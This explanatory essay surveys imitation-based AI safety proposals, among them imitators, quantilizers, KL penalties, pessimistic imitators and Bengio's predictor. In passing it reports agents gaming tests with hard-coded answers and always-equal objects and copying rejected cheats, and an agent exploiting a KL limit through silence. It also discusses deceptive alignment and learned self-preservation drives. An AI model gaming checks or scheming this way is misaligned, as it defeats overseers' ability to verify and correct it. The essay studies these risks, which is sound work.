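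Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. That would catch most agents that hard-coded the expected answers, but not one that returned an object equal to everything. A reviewer that reads the code could catch both, but agents also copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. Deleting rejected code from the shared record might stop this copying, though Vaid has not tested this. It is also unknown what happens if accepted cheats enter a training set. An imitator trained on them could not tell that the tests, and not the code, were wrong.

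## Proposals to copy people, or to stay close to what they do

An imitator that has learned to cheat on tests is a nuisance, but it may still be much safer than a powerful maximiser. Some researchers have therefore suggested that developers of very capable AI build only imitators, or limit how far a maximiser can depart from human behaviour.

### An AI that does only what people do

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let humanity die out. An AI that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that looks just like a human's, so anyone who expects it to take over has to explain how the training would fail so badly.

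One reply is that we can't learn from history what people would do with total power, because nobody has had it. Some people would probably dominate everyone else if they could. This is a serious problem if the imitator has abilities that no person has, because human ambition might then lead it to gain more power than any person has had. It is less of a problem if the imitator is accurate, because its abilities are then roughly human. If developers run many imitators, each may also limit what the others can do.

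The conclusion also covers only threats to humanity. An imitator that poses no such threat can still lie, drive carelessly or help a criminal, because people do all of those things.

### How an imitator might acquire goals

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitators are dangerous. Most of these arguments involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that a very good predictor must decide what to pay attention to. The part that decides this would aim to predict accurately, and could predict better if it first took control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to think it could affect the world. Its choices have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer, and its job ends when the calculation does. The simplest explanation of its experience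 is that its choices affect nothing else, because any other explanation needs an extra rule for how they affect the outside world, and nothing it has observed supports one.

Yudkowsky made the related point in 2023 that an imitator able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. An imitator that predicts how a manager would get some computers built may work out which emails the manager would send without sending them. This answer is less reassuring if developers give the imitator an email account, because its predictions then become its actions. In that case people have to rely on Cohen and Hutter's other answer, that the imitator has learned to plan as people do, a bit lazily and without using every resource it can reach.

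Evan Hubinger and others described a danger called deceptive alignment in a 2019 paper. Suppose part of a network has its own goal and understands that training will change it if it predicts people badly. It then has a reason to predict people well during training, when it would look exactly like an honest imitator, and to pursue its own goal afterwards.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning. In an imitator, the scheming part would need beliefs that don't help it predict people, such as the belief that it will still exist after the next change to the network. They also doubt it could survive training. Some part of the network has to do the predicting, and the schemer only approves the result, which takes no intelligence, so training should gradually turn it into something more useful. The schemer can't prevent this, because its only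 safe choice is to approve, and approving doesn't let it control how training changes it.

They say this argument is not conclusive. It depends on the network's design, and is less clear if the same parameters both predict people and pursue the hidden goal. Even then, they expect the unused ability to fade, just as a network trained on pictures and music would get worse at music if it then trained on pictures alone. The experiments with o3 cast some doubt on the other half of their reply. Those models learned beliefs about their grader from documents and acted on them, so a network can pick up beliefs about its own training from text. But o3 had also been trained for reward, so this isn't evidence that a pure imitator would scheme.

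David Krueger, an AI researcher, raised a different problem in 2019. "Do the task as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do the task as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and then pursue the task by inhuman means. Cohen and Hutter reply that whatever rule the imitator learns has to fit all of its data, and people visibly don't do things as well as possible.

Data can quickly outweigh simplicity. Suppose the simpler rule starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour and gives the best action a probability of 99%, while the human rule gives it 90%. After 100 observations in which people took the best action 90 times, the odds are about 1,800 to 1 in favour of the human rule. However, the data favours the human rule only where people's actions differ from the best ones. In a narrow situation where everyone in the data acted perfectly, the two rules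 fit equally well. Cohen and Hutter think an imitator would still prefer one human rule for everything to a patchwork of human and perfect behaviour, which seems likely but isn't certain.

They also consider an imitator that believes it is writing a story about a superintelligent AI. It would continue the story as a human author would. Human authors can write about characters who know how to take over the world, but they don't know how to do it themselves.

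### The robot that copies failure

These replies assume that the imitator is accurate. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explains why accuracy may be unachievable and why the closest available copy may be a bad one. Christiano sees the appeal of a "copycat" that never does anything its user wouldn't do, since this would be a simple way to rule out most catastrophes. But machines and people have different abilities, and a machine that is superhuman at some things may be unable to match people at others.

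In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By most measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, because the person sometimes does this but never stacks them that slowly. With the robot's behaviour first in the formula, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3$ if the robot always knocks the blocks over, and infinite if it ever stacks them.

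The designer wants the robot to succeed slowly, which the person never does. Failing with blocks is harmless, but a kitchen robot might copy a cook by lifting a pan of boiling water that it can't grip firmly enough to hold. It would be much safer for the robot to do something the cook doesn't, such as leaving the pan on the stove.

A designer could tell the robot to ignore speed when it compares itself with people. But someone would then have to decide which differences matter, which is a large part of writing an objective. Christiano suggests falling back on maximising, either by inferring what outcome the person wanted or by having people score how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. He calls this sensible but still wants to repair direct imitation, because maximising a score brings back the problem of gaming.

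### Chess players who are better than their teachers

Developers who build only imitators give up the kind of improvement that AlphaGo Zero made through self-play, but they don't have to accept the exact level of the people in the data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict moves in human games from the chess website Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models saw only lists of moves and results, not the rules, the ratings or the board.

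The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. On a scale like Elo, a player at that level would win more than 90% of the points against the best player in the first model's data. The models reached this level only when they almost always chose the move they gave the highest probability. When they chose each move as often as they predicted people would, they did not play better than the players they were trained on.

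A setting called temperature controls this. At temperature 1, a model uses its predicted probabilities unchanged. In the usual version, a temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them to add up to 1, so a low temperature favours the most likely move.

Suppose three players each find the right move in a position half the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. A perfect imitator of the group plays the right move 50% of the time and each mistake about 17% of the time, so it is no better than the players. At a temperature of 0.5 it plays the right move 75% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. Lowering the temperature favours the most common move, as a vote would, and the right move is the most common because the players make different mistakes.

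Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator can't outscore the best player without lowering the temperature in their model, where each player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. An imitator that copies this mix of players exactly scores the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best player's score. Lowering the temperature helps only if the players' errors differ. If all three players made the same mistake 60% of the time, an imitator at a temperature near zero would always make it and do worse than any of them.

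Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, a temperature near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. In those positions, a weak player would probably have made a losing mistake.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang's team think its data was not varied enough, and found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. Alternatively, a small network that isn't given the board position may have trouble playing much above 1500, whichever players' games it is trained on. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

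A vote can find the best of the moves that people sometimes play, but not a move that nobody thinks of. Zhang's team say they have shown that errors can be removed, but not that new solutions can be discovered.

### Many imitators working for a long time

Developers could also get more from an imitator by running it faster, for longer or in many copies. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and the copies' errors are independent, a majority vote of 101 copies is correct about 98% of the time. But copies of one model tend to share its misconceptions, and on a question that each copy answers correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is correct only about 2% of the time.

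Besides voting, copies can divide a problem into parts and check one another's work. Christiano also suggests that people could work with an AI's help while a new AI learns to imitate the combined team. The new AI could then help form a stronger team for the next one to imitate. The safety of each step depends on the helper, and an early helper's mistakes could pass to its successors.

In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey thinks that projects of this kind can produce only a superintelligence that thinks faster than people, not better. Speed could still achieve a lot, since everything people have discovered came from human minds with enough time. But people who work on a problem for years change as they learn, while an imitator whose network stays fixed can only take notes. If developers let it keep learning from which attempts succeed, they are training it by reward, and the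 safety argument for pure imitators no longer applies. Running the imitator for a long time also takes it further from its demonstrations, where small errors can compound.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

A quantilizer is a compromise between an imitator and a maximiser. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans a person might follow and how likely each is. The agent ranks these plans by its objective, keeps the top-ranked plans that together make up a share $q$ of the probability, and picks one of these at random. With $q = 1$, it is an imitator. As $q$ gets smaller, it approaches a maximiser restricted to plans that a person might follow.

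Its guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of plan $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Throwing away all but a share $q$ of the probability and rescaling the rest multiplies each surviving probability by at most $1/q$, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

With $q = 0.1$, the expected cost is at most 10 times what it would be under the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know whether the cost is broken vases, angry neighbours or something nobody has thought of.

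The earlier example of a proxy that overrates a disaster shows how well this can work. Among 1,000 equally likely policies, the proxy ranks the one disaster (worth 0) first, the 100 good policies (worth 1) next and the 899 ordinary ones (worth 0.5) last.

| Share kept, $q$ | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitator) | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.99 |
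| 0.01 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.001 (maximiser) | 100% | 0 |

The agent with a KL penalty never averaged more than about 0.74 in the same example. A quantilizer does better here because it limits how much likelier any single policy can become, while a KL penalty limits only an average. That limit also prevents the agent from exploiting heavy-tailed judge errors, which requires making some very rare answers millions of times likelier.

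But a small risk can still be too large when multiplied by ten. If the disaster were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the imitator would average about −0.45 and the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ about −9, so the designer would do better to copy people and accept ordinary results.

### Where quantilizers fail

The guarantee covers only a single choice. If an agent makes ten choices in a row and quantilizes each one separately with $q = 0.1$, some sequences can become $10^{10}$ times more likely. A series of ten unusual steps that a person would take once in a trillion attempts could then happen once in a hundred attempts. The agent could avoid this by making a single choice among plans for the whole day, but then it must rank complete plans and can't easily respond to surprises. MIRI lists repeated games among the weaknesses of quantilizers, along with cases where ordinary actions tend to have very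 high or very low expected utility.

A quantilizer also depends on the base distribution. It can't choose a plan that no person would consider. If people follow a plan once in a million attempts, $q$ has to be about one in a million for the quantilizer to reach it, and the bound on expected harm is then about a million times the harm expected from a person. Most of the plans that would justify building a superhuman machine may be ones that people rarely or never follow.

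Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on what the objective leaves out. If the objective leaves out only harms, and people's usual behaviour keeps those harms small on average, a quantilizer has the best possible guarantee. If it also leaves out benefits of up to $c$, the guarantee gets worse by $c(1-q)/q$, or $9c$ when $q = 0.1$. If the hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If only the benefits are unlimited, either pure imitation or pure maximising has the best guarantee.

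A care home's cleaning robot could run into this problem if its objective counts only clean rooms, because human cleaners also chat with lonely residents. The robot would copy the top tenth of human working days by that measure, and those may be mostly days when the cleaners didn't chat much.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with faulty objectives. In one, the agent controlled a hopping robot and earned reward for leaning forward, although the true aim was to keep moving. In the others, a car had to escape from a valley, and a pinball player could exploit a trick that trapped the ball. The maximisers gamed all three objectives, and the quantilizers beat them every time. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, where it did so by copying the top 1% of about 3,800 demonstrations. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.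 This was a surprise in pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates a true quantilizer, so it can fall short of the guarantee.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training one an open problem. For single answers, however, a very similar method already exists, which is to sample $n$ answers from an imitator and pick the best. This makes any answer at most $n$ times likelier than it would be from the imitator alone, so picking the best of 10 satisfies the same cost bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$.

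### Staying close to an imitator that is unsure

Developers of language models already use a KL penalty to keep a maximiser close to an imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail because the imitator is only an estimate of the person. Suppose a person would never open a certain valve, but the imitator has seen few valves and assigns a 1% chance to opening it. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

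The problem is worst in new situations. The proof uses an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program for predicting the person and gives shorter programs more weight. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well. There is a rival program that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the person will maximise the agent's reward.
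2. Until the event happens, the data can't distinguish the two programs, however much of it there is.
3. If the rival is longer by $\Delta$ bits, it keeps about $2^{-\Delta}$ times as much weight as the original.
4. The agent can wait for the event and then behave as the rival predicts. The total KL cost is about $\Delta$ bits, however long the agent continues.

If $\Delta$ is 20, the imitator assigns the rival a probability of about one in a million. The agent can maximise its reward for the rest of its life while its KL divergence from the imitator stays at about 14 nats, even if no person in the data would ever have behaved that way. Maximising reward is dangerous here because it has a short description, so $\Delta$ can be small.

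More data helps very little. Some events stop being new as data accumulates, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen's team also tested a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when another program scored the student's reply as more positive. Over a whole conversation, the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral's behaviour could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

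With a KL limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the judge gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because after that silence was likely under Mixtral itself and added almost none. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, to fit more replies into the conversation. A limit of 10 was too low for it to do all of this, but it still used most of the permitted divergence to move towards silence.

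A KL limit of 10 allows behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen's team doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within the limit when compared with the imitator, but not when compared with the people the imitator copies. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the agent's in 85% of comparisons at the lower limit and 89% at the higher one.

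The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can make an imitator keep behaving in a simple, inhuman way while incurring only a small penalty. But the most worrying step in the proof is that behaviour can be simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. There were also few runs, and the team discarded one in which the agent had learned little. Still, the result should worry developers who judge the penalty token by token, because in longer conversations the same total allowance for divergence meant less divergence per token, yet the agent was silent at least as often.

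### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend the alternative described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. It therefore follows the principle "don't do anything I might not do".

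Suppose a robot finds a box, and two models of its owner remain plausible. One predicts that the owner would put the box in the cupboard 80% of the time and throw it out 20%. The other predicts that the owner would put it in the cupboard 90% of the time and on a shelf 10%. The pessimistic imitator puts the box in the cupboard with 80% probability, never throws it out or shelves it, and asks the owner what to do with the remaining 20% probability.

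If the correct model $\mu$ is in the set, the pessimistic imitator $\nu$ never gives an action more probability than the real person does. So for any policy $\pi$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

and a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. An action that the person would never take has zero probability, so no agent within the limit can take it. The robot also asks for help less and less as it learns. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, even over an endless life.

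Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Several ordinary imitators that check one another might be a start, but Cohen's team are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the imitators could miss the same possibility. The method also asks for help most in new situations, when a person may not have time to answer. A robot that is unsure about a box can wait, but one driving a car may not be able to. Even if it worked perfectly, this kind of limit would hold back superhuman ability, and the team aim only for a machine that is "decently" superhuman and not catastrophic.

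### Bengio's non-agentic predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, thinks that imitating people and maximising reward are both dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, develops Scientist AI, a 2025 proposal. They argue that a model that learns to imitate human writing plausibly also learns human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards the model for its effect on the people who judge it. The drives and the reward together give it a reason to steer people instead of answering them honestly, although no designer specified that goal.

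The first half of this argument is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitators, though the two papers, both of which Cohen co-wrote, seem to conflict. An accurate imitator with a human wish to survive is about as dangerous as a person, but the same wish is more dangerous in a machine with superhuman abilities. Today's language models are trained both to imitate people and to maximise reward.

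Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor that has no preferences about outcomes. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the available evidence. An imitator asked whether a drug works might write what a salesman would write. The predictor would give a probability for "this drug works", and could separately predict what a salesman would say about it. It could model people who plan and lie without doing either itself.

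The predictor's training would only correct inconsistencies in its beliefs, and would never use the effects its answers have once people rely on them. A predictor trained on those effects might learn that some answers make its later predictions easier by changing the world. If a task needs an agent, programmers would write that part as separate code that people can inspect, and use the predictor as a guardrail. The code might, for example, refuse any action that the predictor gives more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm.

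This fits well with Cohen and Hutter's reply to Yudkowsky, which relies on the predictor never having seen its choices affect the outside world. But Yudkowsky's argument was about prediction in general, so anyone who rejects that reply has the same reason to distrust Bengio's predictor. The case for the design rests on two semi-formal arguments, one for the predictor's accuracy and one for its safety. Both assume that training gets close enough to ideal probabilities.

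Honest predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted predictor says that a bank has a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a prediction of 1% might have kept them calm and also proved accurate. A predictor with no stake in the outcome has no reason to choose one answer over the other, even though the choice affects people.

The separate code for agents raises the older problem of maximising. The predictor would supply very good probabilities for the outcomes of actions, so a programmer could build a maximiser by adding a utility function and a loop to find the best action. The guardrail could stop that maximiser from doing anything the predictor identifies as harmful, but somebody would still have to define harm.
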